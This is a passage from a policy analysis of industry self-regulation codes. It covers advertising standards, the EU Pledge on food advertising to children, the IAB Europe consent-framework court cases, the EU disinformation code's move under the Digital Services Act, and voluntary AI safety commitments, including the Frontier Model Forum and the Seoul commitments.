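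The ASA cannot impose fines, unlike the American brokers' regulator FINRA. If a company ignores a ruling, the ASA can ask newspapers, websites and other media to refuse its advertisements. As a last resort, it can refer the case to a public authority with legal powers. Most companies comply before a referral, because they cannot run a campaign without advertising space.

This system has two advantages over early Responsible Care. Advertisements are public, so a competitor or viewer can spot a breach without inspecting a factory. And the media companies that enforce rulings do not compete with the advertiser, so they are less open to accusations of using the code to harm a rival, though they do lose some income when they turn an advertisement away.

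The European Advertising Standards Alliance, based in Brussels, links the national bodies and the industry associations that support them. When someone in one country complains about an advertisement from another, the alliance helps pass the complaint to the right national body, but it does not judge cases itself. It also publishes recommendations on how these bodies should work, for instance by including independent people on their juries. It represents the system to the EU institutions.

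Some of these arrangements have a basis in EU law. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and on-demand video, asks member states to encourage co-regulation and self-regulation. A 2018 amendment added conditions for the codes. The main interested parties in a country must broadly accept the code, and it must have clear objectives, regular and independent monitoring, and effective enforcement with proportionate sanctions.

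Member states decide how to implement this. In the Netherlands, broadcasters that carry advertising must by law join the industry's advertising code scheme. In the United Kingdom, then an EU member, the communications regulator Ofcom handed day-to-day regulation of broadcast advertising to the ASA in 2004 but kept its own legal powers in reserve. Broadcasters in both countries can no longer avoid the code by choosing not to join, although industry representatives still write much of it.

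A complaints system deals best with individual advertisements that mislead or offend. It is much less suited to harm from the total amount of advertising, because each advertisement may be acceptable on its own.

### Pledges on food advertising to children

A commercial for sweets can be truthful, but children who see thousands of them may eat worse. In 2007 large food and drink companies responded to growing political pressure with the EU Pledge, promising not to advertise less healthy products to children under 12. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, ran the pledge's secretariat.

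The pledge has been a success by the companies' own measure. Consultants hired under it have checked television advertisements and regularly found compliance well above 90%. The European Advertising Standards Alliance has coordinated similar checks of companies' websites.

Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein reviewed the international evidence in *Obesity Reviews* in 2013. They found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high adherence to voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed studies in several countries still found high levels of advertising for less healthy foods. Both kinds of study can be accurate, because industry monitors usually check whether an advertisement broke the pledge, while independent researchers measure what children saw.

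The pledge's definition of advertising to children accounts for much of the gap. A television advertisement counts only if children make up a minimum share of the audience, originally 50%. The companies later lowered this threshold to 35% and then to 30%, when they also raised the age limit to 13. But children also watch a great deal of television with their families, when their share of the audience can fall below the threshold.

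Suppose a cartoon has 200,000 viewers, 60% of them children, and a talent show has 4 million viewers, 15% of them children. A company that moves a commercial from the cartoon to the talent show goes from breaking the pledge to complying with it, even at the strictest threshold. A monitor would record an improvement, although the number of children who see the commercial would rise fivefold, from 120,000 to 600,000.

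The definition of a less healthy product also matters. At first, each company in the EU Pledge could apply its own nutritional criteria, but the companies later agreed on common ones. In the United States, where the industry has a similar initiative, Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer compared advertising on children's television in 2007 and 2013 using criteria the companies had not written. They found no significant improvement in the nutritional quality of the advertised food. In 2013, about 80% of the advertised food was still in the least healthy category.

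Compulsory rules have the same problem if their definition is narrow. Between 2007 and 2009 the United Kingdom introduced binding restrictions on television advertising for less healthy food in and around programmes of particular appeal to children. In a 2012 study in *PLoS ONE*, Adams and colleagues found that broadcasters largely obeyed the restrictions, but less healthy food did not make up a smaller share of the food advertising children saw. Advertisers could still reach children during other programmes. A voluntary pledge with the same definition would probably have had a similar result.

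Under the 2018 amendment to the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, codes on food advertising should effectively reduce children's exposure, so a report of near-perfect compliance would not be enough to show that a code works. But the directive leaves the content of the codes largely to member states and industry, so companies may still influence what counts as exposure.

### IAB Europe and responsibility for a code

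In online advertising, IAB Europe went further and built a code into the technology its members use. The association represents publishers, advertising technology companies and national associations, and is one of several advertising associations that signed the EU's disinformation code. Its own code, the Transparency and Consent Framework, was meant to help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, when they auction advertising space.

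When someone first visits a website that uses the framework, a pop-up asks for permission to collect and share personal data, such as their location, age and search history. The software behind the pop-up turns the answers into a string of characters called the TC String. Companies that might bid to show the visitor an advertisement receive the string so they know what the visitor has accepted or refused. The auction runs on a separate system, OpenRTB, and finishes while the page loads.

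IAB Europe's rules specified how the software had to record people's choices, what the string contained, and how participants stored and shared it. Joining the framework was voluntary, but participants had to follow the rules. IAB Europe could suspend a company that broke them, and the company would then lose the assurance of GDPR compliance that the framework was supposed to provide.

That assurance proved unreliable. In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority, acting on complaints received since 2019, found that the framework itself broke the GDPR. *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022) lists the infringements. IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the TC String, and the pop-ups gave people information too vague for them to understand what they were agreeing to. The association had also failed to appoint a data protection officer or assess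 the framework's risks to privacy.

The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan for correcting the framework. The corrections mattered more than the fine, because they would affect every company that used the framework. One of them required IAB Europe to vet participants strictly, which meant policing its members more closely than before.

The fine depended on whether IAB Europe was a "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. A controller is legally responsible for that processing. IAB Europe replied that it was only a small industry body offering a standard, that it could not see the data, and that its members did the processing. The Brussels Court of Appeal asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

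In March 2024, the EU Court held in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that an industry organisation is a joint controller with its members if it influences the processing of personal data for its own purposes and so helps to determine why and how the data is processed. This applies even if the organisation has no access to the data. But it is not automatically responsible for what companies later do with people's preferences, such as showing targeted advertisements.

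The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) applied this test to the facts in May 2025 and found that IAB Europe had a decisive influence over how participants handled the TC String. The association set the technical specifications, managed the list of participating vendors and enforced the rules, and its own documents described it as the body that governed the framework. It also had its own purpose, which was to keep digital advertising running for the industry it represented. The court noted that Microsoft and Google were among the companies on IAB Europe's board. It upheld the fine but rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB.

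The regulator and the complainants' lawyers described the result differently. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) acknowledges that the court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, but stresses that it confirmed the infringements and the fine. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, deny in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court annulled the whole decision. They say it annulled only three points, and corrected two of them itself by supplying reasons the regulator had left out. The disagreement makes little difference to IAB Europe's responsibility, because the court confirmed on the merits that the association was a joint controller for the TC String.

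Enforcing the corrections has been harder. The regulator approved IAB Europe's plan in January 2023, but suspended the deadline two months later when the association appealed. In January 2026 the Brussels court annulled the approval, as Newman (2026) reported in *Adtech trade body IAB Europe's 'action plan' annulled by Belgian court*. According to IAB Europe (2026), some of the plan's measures concerned processing for which it was not responsible, and the regulator had to make a new, narrower decision. The annulment left the regulator without a valid plan to enforce nearly four years after the original ruling. The courts had also not examined the new version of the framework that IAB Europe released in 2023.

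The case shows that an association can break the law through a code it runs, even if every company joined voluntarily and the association never handles the data itself. The deciding factor was IAB Europe's control over its members' conduct. An association that publishes general advice and lets companies decide how to follow it would face much less legal risk.

This could discourage associations from running strong codes, because the detailed rules and real sanctions that make a code more useful can also make the association a joint controller. IAB Europe warned in *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) that such a broad interpretation would make it harder for organisations to develop standards in Europe. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons raised a similar concern about GDPR codes of conduct, since these have to specify how companies should comply.

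The danger is smaller than these warnings suggest. IAB Europe was fined for failing to meet a controller's duties, and an association that met them could still set detailed rules. The courts also refused to make IAB Europe answerable for everything its members did with the data. Holding the association responsible makes sense because it can correct a flaw in the framework for all participants at once, while a regulator pursuing them one by one would need years.

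The ruling concerns personal data and would not automatically apply to a code for AI models. The AI Act has no equivalent of a joint controller for general-purpose models. An association that ran a weak code for developers of these models could therefore mislead the public about the models' safety without itself breaching the Act.

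## Codes for online platforms in the EU, 2016 to 2025

IAB Europe also helped to write an EU code on disinformation before regulators ruled on its consent framework. The code began as self-regulation in 2018 and became part of the Digital Services Act in 2025.

The Commission had already agreed a voluntary code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2016. The companies promised to review most valid reports of hate speech within 24 hours. Civil society groups could test this by reporting posts and timing the response. A similar target was harder to set for disinformation, because a false story is usually legal and people often disagree about whether it is false.

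### The 2018 code and the people who wrote it

In May 2018 the Commission convened a forum with two groups. A Working Group of large platforms, their trade association and advertising associations wrote the code. A Sounding Board of media organisations, civil society groups, fact-checkers and academics could only comment on it. AIM, the association of brand manufacturers, wrote in its *Statement of the Working Group on the Code of Practice* (September 2018) that the drafters worked under the Commission's guidance and "considerable pressure" to finish quickly.

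The first signatories were four companies and five associations. The companies were Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla. The associations were EDIMA, which represented the platforms and later became DOT Europe, and four advertising bodies: IAB Europe, the World Federation of Advertisers, its Belgian member, and the European Association of Communications Agencies. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

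Associations that signed the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* were "not entering into obligations on behalf of their members". They promised to tell members about the code and to encourage them to join it or respect its principles, "as appropriate". Three of the advertising associations also promised combined reports on what advertisers, agencies and advertising technology firms were doing to control where their advertisements appeared.

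This arrangement did little to increase uptake. Advertising pays for many disinformation websites, so the code needed advertisers as well as platforms. Some national advertising associations joined, but two years later no brand had signed, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020). The combined reports also did not make clear whether companies had extended their usual checks on where their advertisements ran to cover disinformation. The World Federation of Advertisers did launch an alliance on harmful online content in 2019, which the Commission wanted to develop further.

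The code had 15 commitments, covering advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts, help for users, and access for researchers. Six more clauses dealt with measurement, which is why the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* page gives the total as 21. Signatories chose the commitments that suited their services. Many commitments were loosely worded. For example, platforms would use "commercially reasonable efforts" to avoid taking money from sites that misrepresented themselves, and their disclosures about political advertisements "could include" the sponsor's identity and the amount spent.

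Every signatory had to agree to any change in the text. A company could leave at any time, or drop a single commitment. If it refused to comply, the others could at most invite it to withdraw.

The Sounding Board rejected the result. In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), it found "no common approach, no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives". Under the EU's definition, companies that regulate themselves are also responsible for monitoring and enforcing their rules. The board concluded that the code was "by no means self-regulation" because it provided no way to do either. The board could not block the code, which the Working Group published two days later.

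ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objected instead that the Commission was pressing companies to follow its implicit wishes by threatening harsher regulation, with no protection for users' rights. Both criticisms applied to the same text, which was too vague to show what the companies had promised to achieve or which legal posts they might restrict to achieve it.

### What reviewers could verify in 2020

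The signatories had agreed to choose an outside organisation to review their annual reports but never managed to engage one. The Commission therefore relied on the companies' own reports, a study by the consultancy VVA, and monitoring by ERGA, a group of national media regulators.

The reviewers could confirm that platforms had changed their policies and built tools. The most useful tools were public libraries of political advertisements, which the main platforms introduced in the EU before the 2019 European elections. Between March and September 2019, Facebook ran about 444,000 political advertisements in the EU, worth around €31.5 million. Researchers could search the libraries but doubted that they were complete. Regulators also found that when a user shared a political advertisement on Facebook, the label naming who had paid for it disappeared.

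The platforms' figures did not show whether the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation had reduced disinformation. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, but that figure was worldwide and did not show how many fake accounts remained. A rise in deletions could mean that a platform had become better at finding fake accounts or that it had attracted more of them. Google reported 314,288 actions against EU-based advertising accounts for misrepresentation, but the European Commission pointed out that some of the platforms' advertising policies also covered ordinary deceptive business practices.

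The main obstacle was access to data. ERGA (2020) found no mechanism for independently verifying the companies' reports. Platforms usually gave figures for the whole EU, so a national regulator could not tell what had happened in its own country or language. In some cases companies had carried out measures only partially or not at all, and the code's general wording left them room to do so.

Missing definitions made comparison harder still. The platforms had promised to define "issue-based advertising" (advertisements about topics such as health or the environment), but only Facebook did. The code also had no common indicators. To avoid relying on the platforms' figures, VVA proposed monitoring the news use of representative groups of consenting people in each country, so that researchers could measure how often they visited known sources of disinformation.

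The Commission still considered the code worthwhile because it had made the platforms' policies more transparent and given officials a regular way to question the platforms. VVA also recommended keeping the code, but both VVA and ERGA wanted a legal backstop, partly because signatories bore costs that their rivals avoided. TikTok, for example, had not yet joined when conspiracy videos about 5G spread on it early in the pandemic.

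### The 2022 revision

In May 2021 the Commission published detailed guidance on what a better code should contain. The signatories and many new participants then rewrote the code, and 34 organisations signed it in June 2022. The table compares the two versions.

| | 2018 code | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 15, plus 6 clauses on measurement | 44, with 128 specific measures |
| First signatories | 9 | 34 |
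| Declining a commitment | No explanation required | Signatory must explain why it is not relevant |
| Reports | Yearly, without common indicators | Every six months for very large platforms, yearly for others, with set indicators |
| National data | Not required | Required |
| Oversight | Meetings of signatories | Permanent task force chaired by the Commission |
| Effect of an association's signature on its members | None | None |

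The count of 44 comes from *Big tech platforms sign up to new code of practice on disinformation*, a trade press article from the launch; the code's website now gives 43. Each company's report has to describe what the company did and give figures for each service. The signatories also agreed to develop indicators of the code's overall effect on disinformation, much as VVA had proposed.

The task force includes signatories, media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory, a network that studies disinformation. It meets at least every six months, according to the European Commission (2022), and can adapt the commitments as technology and law change.

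The common format gave researchers a standard for checking the companies. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) used it to assess the first reports of Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Despite the increase in indicators, Interface still listed incomplete reporting among the main weaknesses of codes under the Digital Services Act in late 2025.

The 2020 reviews explain what the revision changed but not why companies accepted it. In its 2020 submission on the Commission's plans, Microsoft opposed extending the special reporting on pandemic disinformation to other subjects without the signatories' agreement. Two years later it signed a code with far more reporting. DOT Europe's director also welcomed the new measures as "extensive and ambitious" (DOT Europe, 2022).

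The approaching Digital Services Act is the most likely reason. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including risks linked to disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission said from the start that it wanted the new code to become a recognised way of reducing those risks. At the launch, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, warned that platforms that "repeatedly break the Code" and do not reduce risks properly could face such fines. A company that refused to sign would still have had duties under the Act, but would have known less about what would satisfy the regulator.

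The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also increased political pressure in these years, so it is impossible to isolate the Act's effect. The signatories still controlled the wording. The European Commission's *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes the code as their work and "not endorsed by the Commission", although the code as a whole met the Commission's expectations.

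### Twitter's exit and the Digital Services Act

Twitter signed the EU's disinformation code in 2018 and the revised version in 2022, but left in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. A signatory only has to notify the task force to leave. The other signatories could not hold Twitter to its promises, and expelling it would have been pointless once it wanted to leave.

The Digital Services Act still applied to Twitter after it left the code. In December 2023 the Commission began investigating the platform, by then called X, including its efforts against disinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025). The code's influence on a reluctant company depended almost entirely on the law behind it, because Twitter would have had no comparable duties if it had left in 2019.

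In January 2025 the remaining signatories asked for the disinformation code to become a formal code of conduct under the Act. The Commission and the board of national regulators approved this in February, with effect from 1 July. The text hardly changed, according to *The Code*, a page on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website. The hate speech code had gone through the same process shortly before. Interface describes both codes as "squeezed" into the Act, since companies had agreed to them before the Act existed.

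The Commission now uses the disinformation code as a benchmark when it judges whether a very large platform complies with the Act. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* explains that a platform that rejects a commitment has to show that its own measures work at least as well. But a senior EU official told Euronews (2025) that signing does not "presume innocence". Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, and fines require a breach of the Act. If signatories systematically fail to follow the code, the Act lets the Commission and the board "invite" them to take action.

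The yearly independent audits, which the platforms pay for, are the larger change. If the auditor finds problems, the platform has one month to act on the recommendations and report to the Commission. The audits are real progress, because signatories failed to arrange even a basic outside review of the first code. However, each platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it has used to judge its own compliance, and these can differ between companies, so an auditor could confirm that a platform met a fairly easy standard that the platform itself chose.

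The audit also covers only the commitments a platform has accepted, so companies had a reason to drop some before July 2025. Democracy Reporting International (2025), which had itself signed the code, compared what eleven services accepted in 2022 and in January 2025. The table totals its figures by company, counting a measure once for each service that accepted it.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
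|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, including LinkedIn | 223 | 103 | −54% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google, including YouTube | 226 | 155 | −31% |
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 855 | 583 | −32% |

Fact-checking commitments were among the main ones that platforms dropped. Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn abandoned theirs, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Meta kept its own but hinted that this might change, having just announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States.

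The fact-checkers' network EFCSN found it inconsistent that platforms had accepted these measures when they were voluntary but backed away as the code gained legal force. The retreat makes sense from a company's point of view, because a promise carries little risk until an auditor checks it and a regulator reads the result.

Some of the cuts may have had other causes. Signatories may drop measures that are no longer relevant to their services, and a 2024 EU regulation now covers political advertising. The new American administration was also attacking European rules on online content. Still, the conversion prompted the new lists, and all four companies used it to reduce what they had accepted.

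The number of signatories rose from 34 to 42 over the same period. Eighteen of the 42 were fact-checkers or civil society and research groups, and the very large platforms among the rest belonged to four companies. More groups have joined since, including the climate information organisation QuotaClimat (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Uptake improved when measured by signatures, but the companies with the most influence over disinformation had promised about a third less.

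### Whether lobbying produced co-regulation

Oleart and Bouza García argue in *From self to co-regulation in the EU's approach to disinformation* that the move from self-regulation to co-regulation largely served the platforms' interests, although it looks like a loss for them. They focus on framing, which means defining a problem so that some solutions seem natural and others irrelevant. If disinformation is defined as a technical fault in a useful service, the platforms' engineers are the obvious people to fix it, whereas tracing it to a business that earns money from attention opens up remedies such as limits on targeted advertising or legal liability for what platforms spread.

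According to Oleart and Bouza García, the companies established the technical view by cooperating early. Google and Microsoft sat on an expert group that the Commission set up in January 2018. Technology companies held 6 of its 39 seats, and digital rights organisations held none. The group recommended a code of practice and mostly non-regulatory measures. Monique Goyens, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, voted against the group's report because it ignored the platforms' advertising model. Oleart and Bouza García regard co-regulation as the companies' second choice after self-regulation, and they see the same approach in the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

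The study's process tracing draws on 167 responses to two Commission consultations, on fake news in 2018 and on the future Digital Services Act in 2020, coded for what each organisation saw as the problem and what it wanted done. It also uses 45 interviews and data on meetings between lobbyists and the Commission. The meeting data matter because some companies avoided public consultations. Meta, for example, did not respond to them directly but was active in the expert group and in arranging meetings.

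Only two of the 25 organisations that discussed co-regulation opposed it. Three also asked for regulatory action on harmful content, and seven wanted platforms to have more legal liability. Large technology companies had frequent contact with the Commission's digital department and Breton's office, while only three civil society groups had comparable access to the department. In interviews, representatives of Microsoft and the trade association CCIA argued that the people who understood the technology had to be involved. This resembles the exchange of expertise for access that Bouwen described.

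These findings show broad agreement but are weaker evidence of who created it. Oleart and Bouza García report that of the 11 organisations that had joined the expert group or signed a code, one wanted regulatory action and two wanted more liability. Of the other 14, two wanted regulatory action and five wanted more liability. With so few organisations, the differences could easily be due to chance. Organisations that already preferred a softer approach may also have been more willing to take part.

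In their own chronology, other organisations proposed co-regulation before the platforms did, some of them as critics, which further complicates the argument. In 2018 News Media Europe, which represents publishers, wanted governments to press platforms to do more than the law required. When the platforms took up the idea, they gave it a narrower meaning. In 2020 Google supported codes for "lawful but harmful" content but argued that this content should stay outside the liability rules.

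This gives some support to the rival reading, that co-regulation was a defeat for the lobbies. Companies that had written their own code without outside checks now had to report every six months, pay for audits and answer to a regulator that could impose large fines. Media regulators and the Commission's consultants got the legal backstop they had asked for. The platforms also dropped a third of their commitments as the new system came into force, which is hard to explain if they had designed it to suit themselves.

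The more convincing reading depends on what would have happened without the new system. Suppose a scale runs from 0, where platforms decide everything, to 100, where they are fully liable for harmful content. The platforms want 0, the 2018 code is at 10 and the new system is at 40. On the measure used by Dür and colleagues, the platforms' score is the alternative's distance from their preferred position minus the new system's distance from it. They score 10 − 40 = −30 if the alternative was keeping the 2018 code, and 80 − 40 = +40 if it was a liability law at 80.

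Keeping the old code was not realistic by 2020, when even the Commission's own reviewers wanted something stronger. Germany and France had also turned to national laws on online content, and Google complained in its submission that differing national obligations were fragmenting the EU market. A single European system was probably better for the platforms than a growing number of national laws.

A strict EU law against disinformation was also unlikely. Lobbying was one reason, and another was that publishers and digital rights groups opposed direct regulation of content because they feared governments would use it to restrict legitimate speech. One campaigner told Oleart and Bouza García that there "definitely shouldn't be legislation on disinformation". The companies did not need to persuade these groups that content should be dealt with in a code rather than a law.

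The case that companies influenced the outcome is stronger for the proposed ban on targeted advertising, which the EU institutions dropped after heavy lobbying. Free expression was a much weaker reason to reject this option, since a ban would have restricted how companies sell advertisements, not what users could post. The platforms lost the argument for self-regulation, but they kept the business model that their critics blamed and much of the control over what the code required.

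## The first AI safety pledges and the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2026

Developers of general-purpose AI made their first joint safety pledges in the United States, without a law like the Digital Services Act to back them. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government obtained these commitments directly from the companies, not through an association. On 26 July 2023, days after the first announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched their own association, the Frontier Model Forum.

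### What companies promised the White House

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, partly through red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

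The scope of the commitments changed within two months, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This made more sense for the newer signatories, since a company behind the leaders might never have built a model that the July version covered.

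The White House created no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for breaking them, but companies had some reason to expect binding rules later. The official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, mentions plans for an executive order and legislation, and the signatories intended to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden issued the order that October, but his successor rescinded it. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, but FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some of the 16 companies would say publicly, before the change of administration, that they would stick to them.

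### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Its members' fees pay for its work, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It is therefore less independent of its members than Britain's Advertising Standards Authority is of advertisers. Independence matters less for the Forum because it does not judge complaints, but its board is unlikely to approve guidance that several members strongly oppose.

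To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations, and that its own safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's activities and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Amazon and Meta joined on these or similar terms in May 2024. The published criteria include no later audits or grounds for expulsion, so the Forum has less control over its members than Responsible Care had after 2005.

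The Forum's five workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. It also runs an AI Safety Fund, which began awarding research grants in April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to July 2026. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. That wording is fair for a young field, but it makes those briefs hard to treat as rules.

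The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, though it responded to five consultations by American government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026 and testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. American law generally does not count public comments or testimony as lobbying, so the Forum's statement can be accurate. But in Bouwen's account of lobbying, officials want technical expertise most from companies, and the Forum supplies it. Its members also give up little by keeping the Forum out of lobbying, because they can still lobby on their own and through general trade associations.

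### What the Seoul commitments left open

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained more specific promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all six Forum members as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

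Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). If the company cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. The White House commitments contained nothing comparable.

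However, the Seoul text does not define an intolerable risk. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and then judges whether a model has crossed them. Suppose one company considers it intolerable for a model to help a novice make a known biological weapon, while a second sets its threshold at helping an expert invent a new one. If both build a model that can help the novice but not the expert, the first company must add safeguards or withhold the model to keep its promise, but the second can release the model unchanged and still keep its own.

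Companies can also revise their approach if they publicly explain why, and they can withhold details if publishing them would reveal more commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. They must explain how outsiders help to assess their models, but the words "if at all" allow them to involve none. No organisation is responsible for checking any of this.

Still, signatories have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of situations they would find intolerable, and it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Critics can therefore compare two companies' frameworks and ask why one tolerates what the other does not. At the same summit, 27 governments agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have removed such differences, but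 developers had to set their own until governments agreed on them.

### The Forum's guidance on safety frameworks

The Forum's technical reports cover much the same subjects as the Seoul commitments. Between April and August 2025 it published four reports, on capability assessments, risk categories and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments, all of which companies have to address in their frameworks. A fifth, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the five deals mainly with the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds.

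The timing limited how much the reports could shape the first frameworks. The Forum published a brief about the components of a framework in November 2024, followed by one about thresholds on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its longer report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, appeared in June, four months after companies were due to set their thresholds. For members that had met the deadline, the report could only describe or refine choices they had already made.

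The Forum also presents these reports as advice. Wang and colleagues quote its stated aim to "examine how [Frontier AI] frameworks can be implemented effectively". That aim concerns how a company carries out its framework, while the Seoul text left open how much risk a framework may allow. Members do not have to follow the advice to remain in the Forum.

The Forum's membership criteria are closer to a rule. They are clearly looser than the Seoul text on deployment and somewhat stricter on outside evaluation. Seoul signatories promise not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. A Forum member needs no thresholds and only has to show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. Members must also show that they support outside evaluation, whereas Seoul signatories should consider the results of independent tests "as appropriate".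 Supporting third-party evaluations in general is still a much weaker commitment than letting an outsider test every new model.

Later practice suggests that some thresholds affect how companies act. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by a Chinese government think tank, several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, applied stronger safeguards when they released their most advanced models. But each company decided for itself when to do this. The Forum's guidance probably makes the frameworks easier to write and compare, but it does not change a company's freedom to decide which risks it will accept.

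### The information-sharing agreement

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, they tasked it with setting up secure ways to share information about AI risks, much as they had just promised the White House. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement 20 months later, in March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

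The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* of February 2026 that members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, such as a biology question that could come from either a vaccine researcher or an attacker. It said the exchanges had helped companies make their models safer.

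The Forum did not describe any incidents or disclose how many warnings members had exchanged, which companies had sent them, or whether anyone had changed a model as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members warn each other or whether one company supplies most of the information.

Some of this secrecy is necessary. Attackers could use a published jailbreak, and a company may hide an embarrassing weakness if it expects to be named in a report. But an attacker would learn little from the total number of warnings or the usual time between a warning and a fix. The Forum could publish both figures without naming any company, and they would show whether the agreement works.

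The agreement does not yet include governments. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first, then set up further channels, including some with governments, "as needed". It took a firmer position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency. The Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting and advised against sharing arrangements that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations".

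This advice has a sensible basis, since engineers will be slower to warn a competitor if the warning can start a legal process. It also suits the members, because regulators learn less about their problems. The American nuclear operators' institute reached a compromise by passing its findings to the regulator on two occasions. The Forum has announced no similar exception for a member that fails to fix a serious danger.

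### Grading the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept their promises to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator required. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the full team of four settled disagreements.

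The average score was 53.3%, compared with 52% in the first version of the study (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The pattern resembles the one in Responsible Care, where companies did better on what already served their interests.

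But the scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well and say little about it, because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more. Some high scores also mean little. Several of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images make no models that produce either.

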